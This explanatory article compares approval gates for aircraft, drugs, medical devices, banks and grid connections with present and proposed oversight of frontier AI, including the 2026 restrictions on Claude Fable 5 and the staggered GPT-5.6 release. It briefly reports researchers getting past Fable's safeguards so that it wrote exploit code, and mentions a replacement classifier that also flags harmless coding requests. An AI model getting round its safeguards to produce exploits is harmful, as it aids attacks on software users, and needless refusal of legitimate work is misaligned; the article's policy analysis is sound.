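# Pre-deployment approval in aviation, medicine, finance and the electricity grid, and whether it transfers to AI

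## How approval gates work

An approval gate is a rule that an activity may not begin until an authority has reviewed the required evidence and approved the activity. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and an airliner of a new design may not carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design. Medical devices, banks and power plants also face gates. Most products do not, so a firm can sell a new chair or accounting program without prior approval. Since at least 2023, people inside and outside the AI industry have proposed a gate for the most capable AI models, usually naming the drug or aviation regulator as the example to follow.

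*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines an approval gate as an arrangement in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before some later step, such as putting a product on sale, and uses the results to decide whether the firm may take that step. Required testing and the power to refuse are each much weaker alone. A regulator that can't refuse may end up with alarming results and no way to act on them, while one that can't require tests has to decide based on whatever the applicant chooses to show.

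Together, the two powers change how firms behave. The regulator can dictate how a firm runs a trial, because the firm needs results that the regulator will accept. The firm also tests more than it otherwise would, because the regulator usually sets a higher bar for launch than the firm would. Carpenter and Ezell point out that most of the system's cost comes from those extra experiments, and comparatively little from the agency's own decision. Over time, drug companies also have good reason to keep the regulator's trust, because they earn more from their newest products than from their old ones and so will return with new applications.

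An approval gate also puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a product stays off the market if nobody can tell whether it is safe. *Safe before sale* (2023), a study by the British Ada Lovelace Institute of what AI oversight could take from the FDA, lists this among the core features that reduce risk.

Approval depends on several conditions, and Carpenter and Ezell list the ones that hold for drugs. The regulator can identify the product to approve (the molecule) and the firm behind it. The tests measure the risks that matter. For instance, reviewers know to look for liver damage because many drugs strain the liver, and they can estimate its probability from a large body of research. The regulator can also tell when a drug is being developed or tested, which is easier when trials take place in hospitals and insurers pay only for listed products. Much of the argument over an FDA for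 AI is about whether these conditions also hold for AI.

### What falls short of a gate

A factory that makes medical devices must register with the FDA and list its products, but according to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*, registration "does not in any way denote clearance or approval".

Disclosure rules require more from companies. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file its audited accounts and a description of its business and management with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Officials may check that the filing meets the disclosure rules, but the SEC leaves investors to judge whether the shares are a good investment. A company with poor prospects can sell its shares if it describes those prospects honestly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also relied on disclosure. It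 required developers of certain large models to report some test results to the government but gave no official the power to stop a release.

US car makers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the safety standards but does not approve cars before sale. Each year it picks a sample of models, buys the cars from ordinary dealerships and pays independent laboratories to test them, according to its *OVSC Mission*. A failure triggers an investigation that can end in a recall. The standards are as binding on car makers as aviation standards are on aircraft makers, but the first official test may come after customers have been driving the car for months. The agency's stated reason for self-certification, in its *Recommended Best Practices for Importers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment*, is that it saves the cost and time of government-mandated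 testing. The European Union does require approval before cars are sold, so nothing about cars themselves forced the US to choose self-certification.

The FDA lets companies sell many non-prescription medicines without prior approval, taking their word that the products follow its published rules on acceptable ingredients, doses and labels. The FDA's *How Drugs are Developed and Approved* compares these rules to a recipe book.

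Liability is the least like an approval gate. Courts can make a company pay for the injuries it causes, and the fear of paying may make it careful, but normally somebody has to get hurt before a court acts. Liability can also operate alongside a gate. Patients often sue the makers of approved drugs, and Carpenter and Ezell warn against ruling out one kind of regulation because another has been chosen.

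### The existing gates

**Aircraft.** Any interested person may apply for a type certificate, which approves an aircraft design, under the FAA rules reprinted in ARSA's *Regulatory Compliance Training* (2024). In practice the applicant is a manufacturer. The FAA first establishes the certification basis, which lists the requirements the design must meet, and adds special conditions for novel features where needed. The manufacturer then writes certification plans stating whether it will show compliance with each regulation by test, analysis, inspection or simulation. It builds prototypes, which FAA staff inspect, and tests them on the ground and in flight, with FAA staff overseeing the flight tests. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases. Under the U.S. Code's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design organization certificates*,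 the FAA must issue the certificate once it finds that the aircraft is properly designed and manufactured, performs properly and meets the minimum standards. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also requires the FAA to find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. The type certificate covers only the design. The FAA issues a separate production certificate when it is satisfied that the factory can reproduce the design accurately, and each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA's European counterpart is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency.

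**Drugs.** A drug must pass one gate before human trials and another before sale. The company (the sponsor) sends the FDA its laboratory and animal results with a trial plan, and may begin giving the drug to people 30 days later unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". After the trials, the sponsor files a New Drug Application. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* requires the application to include full reports of the safety and effectiveness investigations, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. FDA physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each review their own part, inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data, and a senior official decides. The review team has 6 to 10 months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. The FDA must refuse a drug if tests show it is unsafe or if there is too little information to tell. The law also requires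 "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, meaning adequate and well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug does what its label promises. Approval allows the sponsor to market the drug for a stated disease and group of patients, called the indication. In the EU, the European Medicines Agency assesses the evidence for cancer drugs, biotechnology products and many others, and the European Commission grants the authorisation.

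**Medical devices.** Devices range from elastic bandages to heart valves, so the FDA sorts them into three classes by risk and sets different requirements for each. Many of the simplest need no application. The maker of a typical device in the middle class files a 510(k), named after a section of the statute, to show "substantial equivalence", meaning that the new device is as safe and effective as a "predicate" already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it *clears* the device. The riskiest class, which includes devices that keep a patient alive, needs premarket *approval*, for which the manufacturer must supply valid scientific evidence about the device itself. The FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* explains that the 510(k) standard is comparative, while approval rests on an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. A novel device of low or moderate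 risk with no predicate can take a third route, called De Novo. In the EU, notified bodies do much of this work. The European Commission describes them as organisations that national governments designate to assess products, and they charge fees. A manufacturer may have to involve one before it can sell a device, depending on the device's risk class. There were 51 notified bodies for the main device regulation at the time of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which conceded that an early shortage of them had created bottlenecks.

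**Banks.** To open a national bank in the US, applicants need a charter from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bureau of the Treasury. They submit a business plan, financial projections, the records of the proposed managers and proof of enough starting capital. They can apply to a state regulator instead. Either way, a bank that takes ordinary deposits will generally need federal deposit insurance, which requires a separate review by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Capital is the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. A bank must keep enough of it against its risk-weighted assets (each asset multiplied by a factor for its riskiness) for as long as it stays open, but no official approves each loan. Capital requirements involve prior approval only when the bank seeks its charter and when it wants to calculate some of its requirement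 with its own risk models, which needs its supervisor's permission. In the euro area, the European Central Bank grants bank licences on proposals from national supervisors.

**The electricity grid.** The developer of a wind farm or a gas plant applies to the operator of the transmission network, which may be a utility or a regional body such as PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states between New Jersey and Illinois. The developer submits a deposit, proof that it controls the site, and technical data for modelling the plant. In the system impact study, engineers simulate the existing grid with the plant added and check what happens when a line fails or demand peaks. The operator then works out which upgrades the connection needs and what the developer must pay, and they sign an interconnection agreement. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) sets the procedure for most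 US transmission and leaves the individual studies to the operators. Large electricity users, including data centres, go through comparable studies under rules that vary more from place to place. In the EU, a common network code sets technical requirements for generators, and the network operator issues the notices that allow a plant to energise and run. Unlike the other product gates, such as drug review, which protects patients, grid review mostly protects everyone already connected, whose power may go out if a new plant overloads a line or disrupts the voltage. Grid engineers have little interest in whether the plant's own customers get a good product.

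### The disasters behind them

The approval gate for drugs has the clearest origin. In the summer of 1937 Harold Watkins, a chemist at the S.E. Massengill Company, developed a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company's laboratory checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous, and no law required them to. It contained diethylene glycol, a deadly chemical used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes an AI gate modelled on the FAA's, recounts how the FDA sent out nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to recover the shipments. More than 100 people had died by the time they retrieved the last of the drug. The next year Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

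The 1938 gate was weak. The FDA had 60 days to object to a drug, and if it didn't, the company could go ahead. The agency also couldn't require evidence that the drug worked. This changed after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had held up the American application, and 17 affected children were born in the United States, some of them after the company gave samples to doctors for testing. The gate had mostly worked, but Congress strengthened it anyway. The Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962 made companies prove effectiveness in trials, extended the review period to 180 days and, for the first time, required the FDA to explicitly approve a drug before it could be sold.

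Aviation's approval gate is less closely linked to a disaster. The federal government began certifying aircraft designs in 1927, under a law that much of the young industry had lobbied for. The FAA's present powers go back to the Federal Aviation Act of 1958, which Congress passed two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard. The collision did more to create the agency than to establish design approval, because the failure was in air traffic control and not in either aircraft's design.

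International capital standards, unlike bank charters, can be traced to a single bank failure. In June 1974, German regulators closed Bankhaus Herstatt while New York was still open, and banks that had already paid it in marks did not get the dollars it owed them. Within months, the central bank governors of the leading economies set up the Basel Committee, which agreed on the first common capital requirement in 1988.

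FERC issued its standard procedure for connecting large power plants to the grid largely because utilities that owned both wires and power plants could use the connection process to keep competitors out. The procedure therefore restricts the utilities as well as the applicants. FERC issued it three weeks before the case that people cite most for the grid, the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada and led Congress to make reliability standards mandatory.

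*Certified Safe* compares AI in 2024 to the quiet period before Watkins's elixir. The comparison is fair as an account of how drugs came to be regulated, but the early history of aviation suggests that an industry may also ask for an approval gate itself when it needs public confidence.

### What an AI gate would apply to

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. During training, computers adjust a very large set of numbers, the *weights*, until the model does well at a task such as predicting the next piece of a text. The weights then largely determine what the model does. They are stored as a computer file, so unlike an airliner, they can easily be copied. Someone who gets a copy hasn't paid for the training, but *Certified Safe* stresses that they are in much the same position as if they had trained the model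 themselves. Some developers publish their weights, while others keep them on their own servers and sell access.

*Fine-tuning* is further training, usually on much less data, that changes how an existing model behaves. Developers use it to make a model helpful and to teach it to refuse dangerous requests. Someone else who has the weights can use it to remove those refusals, so the model in use may differ from the one a regulator tested.

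An *agent* is a model running in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can work through a task in many steps and act on what it finds. The same weights may be used in a chatbot that helps with homework and in an agent that changes files on a company's servers, and a regulator can learn only a limited amount about one by testing the other.

*Frontier developers* are companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Internal deployment* is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not it later releases the model publicly. Drugs have no close equivalent, because a drug earns its owner nothing until the FDA approves it, whereas an AI company can use an unreleased model to write code and run experiments as soon as training ends. Thieves can also steal the model's weights before release.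 Approval required only at release would come too late to address internal use or theft, so *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator authorise the training of the largest models as well as their release.

Wherever such a gate stood, its designers would have to settle who applies, on what evidence, who decides and what the applicant gets. The existing US gates settle it like this:

| Gate | Applicant | Evidence | Decider | Thing granted |
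|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft type certification | Usually the manufacturer | Engineering data, analyses, ground and flight tests against an agreed certification basis | FAA | Type certificate for the design; separate certificates for production and for each aircraft |
| Drug approval | Sponsor | Laboratory and animal studies, human trials, manufacturing data, proposed label | FDA | Permission to market for a stated indication |
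| Device clearance, 510(k) | Manufacturer | Comparison with a device already on sale | FDA | Clearance to market |
| Device premarket approval | Manufacturer | Scientific evidence of the device's own safety and effectiveness | FDA | Approval to market |
| Bank charter | Founders | Business plan, projections, managers' records, starting capital | Comptroller of the Currency or a state regulator | Permission to operate as a bank |
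| Internal risk models | An existing bank | The models and their record of performance | The bank's supervisor | Permission to calculate part of its capital requirement with them |
| Grid interconnection | Developer of the plant | Site documents, technical data, the operator's own simulations | Network operator, under FERC rules in most of the country | Agreement to connect, with the upgrades to pay for |

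## The approvals AI faces now and those proposed

No American law requires a developer to get approval before releasing an AI model. Even so, in June and July 2026 the US government kept two of the world's most capable models from most customers for two to three weeks each. It used an export-control law against one developer and asked the other to limit access. China requires something close to approval for chatbots and other services open to the public, and the European Union will require outside approval for a few uses of AI.

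### Voluntary testing and disclosure in the United States

The government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It tests models under voluntary agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first ones in 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. But CAISI can't make a company submit a model or stop a release if the results are alarming, and Carpenter and Ezell treat both powers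 as essential to a gate.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners. Unlike an aircraft manufacturer, which knows its certification basis before it starts testing, an AI developer learns its model's result on the classified benchmark only if officials choose to share it.

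An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review. Trump called off its signing in May, hours before the ceremony, over concerns that it could slow American companies competing with China. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) recounts that the final version cut the period to 30 days and added a clause saying that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore can't cite that section as their authority for a licence, but the clause doesn't ban licensing, and the order leaves their existing statutory powers intact. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

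The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, is also voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's subjects. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page text calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. A company that broke the accord would face embarrassment but no legal penalty, and no official decides whether a company may release a model. The text mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

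Binding state laws require AI developers to disclose risks, but not to get approval before release. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the two states also require system cards, which are published with a model and describe its capabilities and risks. Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in 2026. The New York legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but that rule was dropped in negotiations with the governor. Even under that bill, the developer would have made the first judgement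 about the risk. The states' powers over AI are roughly like the SEC's over shares, in that they can punish a company for hiding a risk but can't refuse a release because the risk is too high.

### The withdrawal of Fable and the delay of GPT-5.6

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. It released Fable to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests.

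On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic by letter that it now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

In the letter, Lutnick gave no basis for the restriction but threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of the reasons. It says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote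 code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but officials had given it only verbal evidence for their own view, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that administers export controls, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter and said none needed to.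 The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary export licence applications.

The legal basis was shaky. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, and nobody had used the military-intelligence rule to restrict every foreigner before.

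Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers distillation, the best argument for Commerce. A foreign laboratory can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, so access might amount to handing over the technology. But the regulations don't treat giving a foreigner in the US the compiled version of a program as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. It's hard to see why distillation, a more remote possibility, should make access an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

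It did so in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos without a licence to organisations named in an annex (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). For Fable, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

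OpenAI had been discussing the launch of GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Fable's withdrawal (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Officials were worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use such models to find and exploit software flaws, DW reported. At the government's request, OpenAI opened the model on 26 June to only about 20 organisations (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*). OpenAI proposed the names and the government gave feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI's own policy didn't call for the delay, because GPT-5.6 was below the company's "critical" threshold for cyber risk. In tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, it had found the beginnings of an exploit but hadn't produced a working one. The government's framework for such releases did not exist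 yet.

After more CAISI testing, the model went on general release on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing a source familiar with the situation, reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission. But a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing "rest entirely with the companies".

The official's statement was legally true of GPT-5.6, since OpenAI could have refused the request. But the request came within two weeks of Commerce forcing a rival's best model off the market. Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the route in the executive order. The statement wasn't true of Fable, because for 18 days Anthropic needed a government licence to offer it to foreigners.

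The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". The government evaluated the models, kept them off the market and then let them return, and nobody outside knows why it considered them too dangerous at first and safe enough later. Cato opposes an FDA for AI, but it considers this arrangement worse in some ways, because the FDA must at least decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under a statute and with oversight from Congress. Cato wants Congress to set narrow rules with public reasons and a right to challenge them.

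Most of this charge holds up. The White House responded to the word "permission" but not to the complaint about missing standards. Cato also warns that companies that skip the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation, but the Fable case suggests that cooperating may not protect them either. Anthropic worked with the government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards, and Commerce still acted against it three days after release. A drug company that passes the FDA's review gets an approval it can rely on unless new evidence turns up. Anthropic got no such approval, because the testers had no power to grant one.

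### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by use. Its high-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, as well as AI safety components in regulated products. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. For most of these uses the provider does the assessment itself, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database, so nobody outside the company can block the sale beforehand. The main exceptions are some biometric systems and AI in products, such as many medical devices, that already need approval from an outside assessor called a notified body. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that year the EU's legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August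 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

General-purpose models have had their own rules since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or individual calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. It doesn't have to wait for the Commission's approval. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. It can therefore stop a model like Fable, but usually only once the model is on the market.

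China comes closest to requiring approval before deployment. Its 2023 measures on generative AI cover services open to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice covers most chatbots, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. Registration is formally a filing, but officials test the service themselves and can hold it up, and the service can't properly launch without it. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later.

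China's technical standard for these assessments has public pass marks. The provider must put together at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Chinese applicants know much more about the test than Anthropic or OpenAI did in June. But the first category of unacceptable content is whatever violates "core socialist values", including calls to subvert the state. The assessment mainly checks what a chatbot will tell people, and does little to test whether the underlying model could break into a bank's computers.

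### Drug-style and aviation-style proposals

In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has also called for drug-style approval. Taken literally, these proposals would keep a model off the market until an official approved it.

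Just Security's article accepts that the comparison is imperfect, since a model is less fixed than a drug. But it argues that cybersecurity is the exception where a binding approval requirement could work now. Testers can check whether a model exploits a real vulnerability, so officials could turn the executive order's benchmark into a requirement. The Fable dispute suggests this would be harder than it sounds. Anthropic accepted that its model had done what Amazon's researchers reported, but disagreed with the government about whether this mattered, given that older models could do the same. A benchmark can measure what a model can do, but officials would still have to decide how much capability is too much, and how easy safeguards must be to bypass before they count as inadequate.

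In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likens frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He proposes regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA, with compulsory testing by a qualified third party and a government power to block or reverse a release.

Anthropic (2026) sets out the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June. The rules would cover a developer whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, provided it also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would address four risks:

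- biological weapons
- cyberattacks
- loss of control over AI systems
- automated research and development that could make the other three worse

The developer would test for each risk and publish a system card with each significantly more capable model, plus an overall risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would publish a review of the risk report.

The framework offers several ways to block or deter dangerous models. In one, a government agency could act if the developer had not published the required documents, or if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest or had too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's assessment or the evaluator's review found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards working. The agency could seek a fine, or a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem. In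 extreme cases, it could seek limits on models already in use.

This arrangement is much weaker than the FAA's approval requirement because a developer could release a model without waiting for anyone's decision. The evaluator reviews the latest risk report, which may be months old when a new model comes out. The arrangement is closer to American self-certification for cars, and a reader who knew only the aviation comparison would wrongly expect it to include a requirement to wait. Anthropic presents it as a range of options and suggests that governments could start with a lighter version, so a legislature could still add that requirement.

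In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and pacing the frontier as a whole. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The June framework covers internal use mainly through reporting, whereas the November plan would let the government control training and internal use directly, and so deal with risks that arise before release.

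### Favouritism, speech and capture

Apart from delay, the main objections to approval concern who would control it. Cato predicts that officials would use it to punish companies they dislike. Anthropic was an obvious target in 2026, when Basu described Amodei as "a MAGA bogeyman". There is no public evidence that politics played a part in the Fable order, but Lutnick gave no reasons in his letter, so outsiders can't easily rule it out.

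Anthropic's framework offers three safeguards against this. The agency might have to go to court for every penalty, with a fast track or temporary orders for emergencies. It might have to treat equally capable models alike, with quick judicial review for a developer that objects. Or the law might let it act only on violations listed in the statute, not on its own assessment of risk. This last rule would make favouritism much harder, but it could also stop the agency from acting when the developer and the evaluator had both missed a danger. Frances Kelsey held up thalidomide because she had doubts about the evidence, and an official under this rule would have much less room to do the same.

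The objection about speech is partly constitutional. American courts are very suspicious of requirements to get official permission before publishing, and people use AI models to write and to find information. The customer that sued over Fable argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some sanctions powers. Courts have not settled how far such protection extends to AI models. Limiting the agency to four catastrophic risks would help, since none concerns a model's opinions. China's registration system shows how an approval requirement can work when the regulator has power over opinions.

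Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry, or its biggest companies, comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The suspicion is reasonable, given that Anthropic intends to put substantial money behind its own legislative proposal. The size thresholds partly address it by exempting start-ups with modest revenue and research spending, so larger companies could not use the rules to keep them out of the market. However, a small developer with a dangerous model would also be exempt. Large developers might also shop around for a lenient evaluator, so Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign them at random.

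The informal system of mid-2026 also favours big companies. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions about GPT-5.6. When Fable came back, Anthropic promised the government dedicated research teams and a large allocation of computing power. A small developer that received a letter like Lutnick's could offer very little such help.

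## What is approved: product, use, company or connection

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos in June 2026, officials first considered a model, but soon they were also considering its customers and safeguards. Nobody had decided beforehand which of these needed approval. Legislators and regulators decided this long ago for aircraft, drugs, banks and power plants, with a different answer for each.

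The FAA approves an aircraft design, then each aircraft built to it. An airline also needs its own certificate, which it gets by showing that it has the staff, maintenance and procedures to fly safely. It makes sense to check all three because a bad design endangers every aircraft of the type, a bad weld endangers one, and a careless airline can crash an aircraft with neither fault.

The FDA approves a molecule for an indication, so a company that wants to market it for a second disease needs new evidence and a new approval. A bank charter goes to a company and doesn't list the loans the bank may make. A grid operator approves a plant of a given size at a given point on the network. The same turbines 50 miles away need a new study, because the result depends mostly on the lines nearby.

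*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) offers a reason why drugs are approved as products and banks as companies. Drug development is slow and doesn't change much from year to year, and once a drug has shipped, its maker's later actions rarely make it more dangerous. Financial products change quickly, and a failure inside a bank can suddenly make a safe product risky.

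### Off-label prescribing

A general-purpose AI model has no equivalent of a drug's indication, the specific use for which the drug is approved. The closest existing case is a drug already on the market, which American doctors can generally prescribe for unapproved uses. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for Congress, explains that the FDA regulates the drug and its manufacturer while the states regulate clinicians. A doctor may therefore depart from the disease, dose, age group or length of treatment on the label, which is called off-label use. The FDA leaves this decision to the doctor, and its *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* reminds patients that the agency has not found the drug safe and effective for that use. The manufacturer has much less freedom to promote off-label uses. In 2018 AstraZeneca settled a case in which Texas accused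 it of promoting Seroquel, an antipsychotic labelled for adults, for use in children.

Off-label use is common, though estimates vary with the definition. *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, 2006) found that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in 2001 was off-label, and that about 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) analysed 1.6 million American prescriptions from 2016 to 2021 and put the off-label share at 25%. That figure counts a prescription as on-label if the drug's label covers any condition the patient had. The share rises to 44% if the label has to cover the condition the patient was taking the drug for.

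Some off-label prescribing is good medicine. More than half of cancer drug use is off-label, according to Bodie, who cites a 2018 study of 451 uses listed in a reference guide that Medicare relies on. About 56% of the listed uses were off-label, and the study classified 91% of those as well accepted. But the study looked only at uses that experts had already endorsed, so it doesn't show how many off-label cancer prescriptions lack support.

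The best evidence on harm from off-label use comes from Quebec. Eguale and colleagues, in *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (2016), followed 46,021 patients and found 19.7 adverse events per 10,000 person-months of off-label use, against 12.5 for on-label use. After adjustment for differences between patients and drugs, the off-label rate was 44% higher. The difference was small and not statistically significant where strong evidence supported the off-label use, but about 81% of the off-label prescriptions lacked such evidence, HMP Global Learning Network reported. The study was observational, so it may have missed some differences between the patients, but it suggests that the risk depends more on the strength of the evidence for a use than on whether the use is approved.

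Companies often have little reason to produce that evidence. The FDA approved trazodone for depression in 1981, and doctors now mostly prescribe it for insomnia. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that at least 85% of the 24 million American prescriptions for trazodone in 2019 were off-label. Patients and insurers spent about $195 million that year on trazodone for insomnia, roughly ten times the typical cost of a trial for FDA approval. Nobody has run a trial big enough to settle whether it works for insomnia. A manufacturer that paid for one might learn that the drug does nothing for sleep and lose most of its trazodone sales. If the result were good, rival makers of the generic would share the benefit.

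Society tolerates this largely because a licensed professional decides whether each patient gets the drug. The doctor has examined the patient, can stop the treatment, and may be sued or lose their licence if it goes badly. According to The Doctors Company's *Off-Label Use*, the legal standard is what similarly trained practitioners would do. For some dangerous drugs, the FDA also restricts who may prescribe or dispense them. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) calls doctors and insurers a second line of defence, since they can refuse a drug that the FDA has approved. Insurers seem to have been a weak check on trazodone, since they paid about as much per prescription for off-label use as for on-label use.

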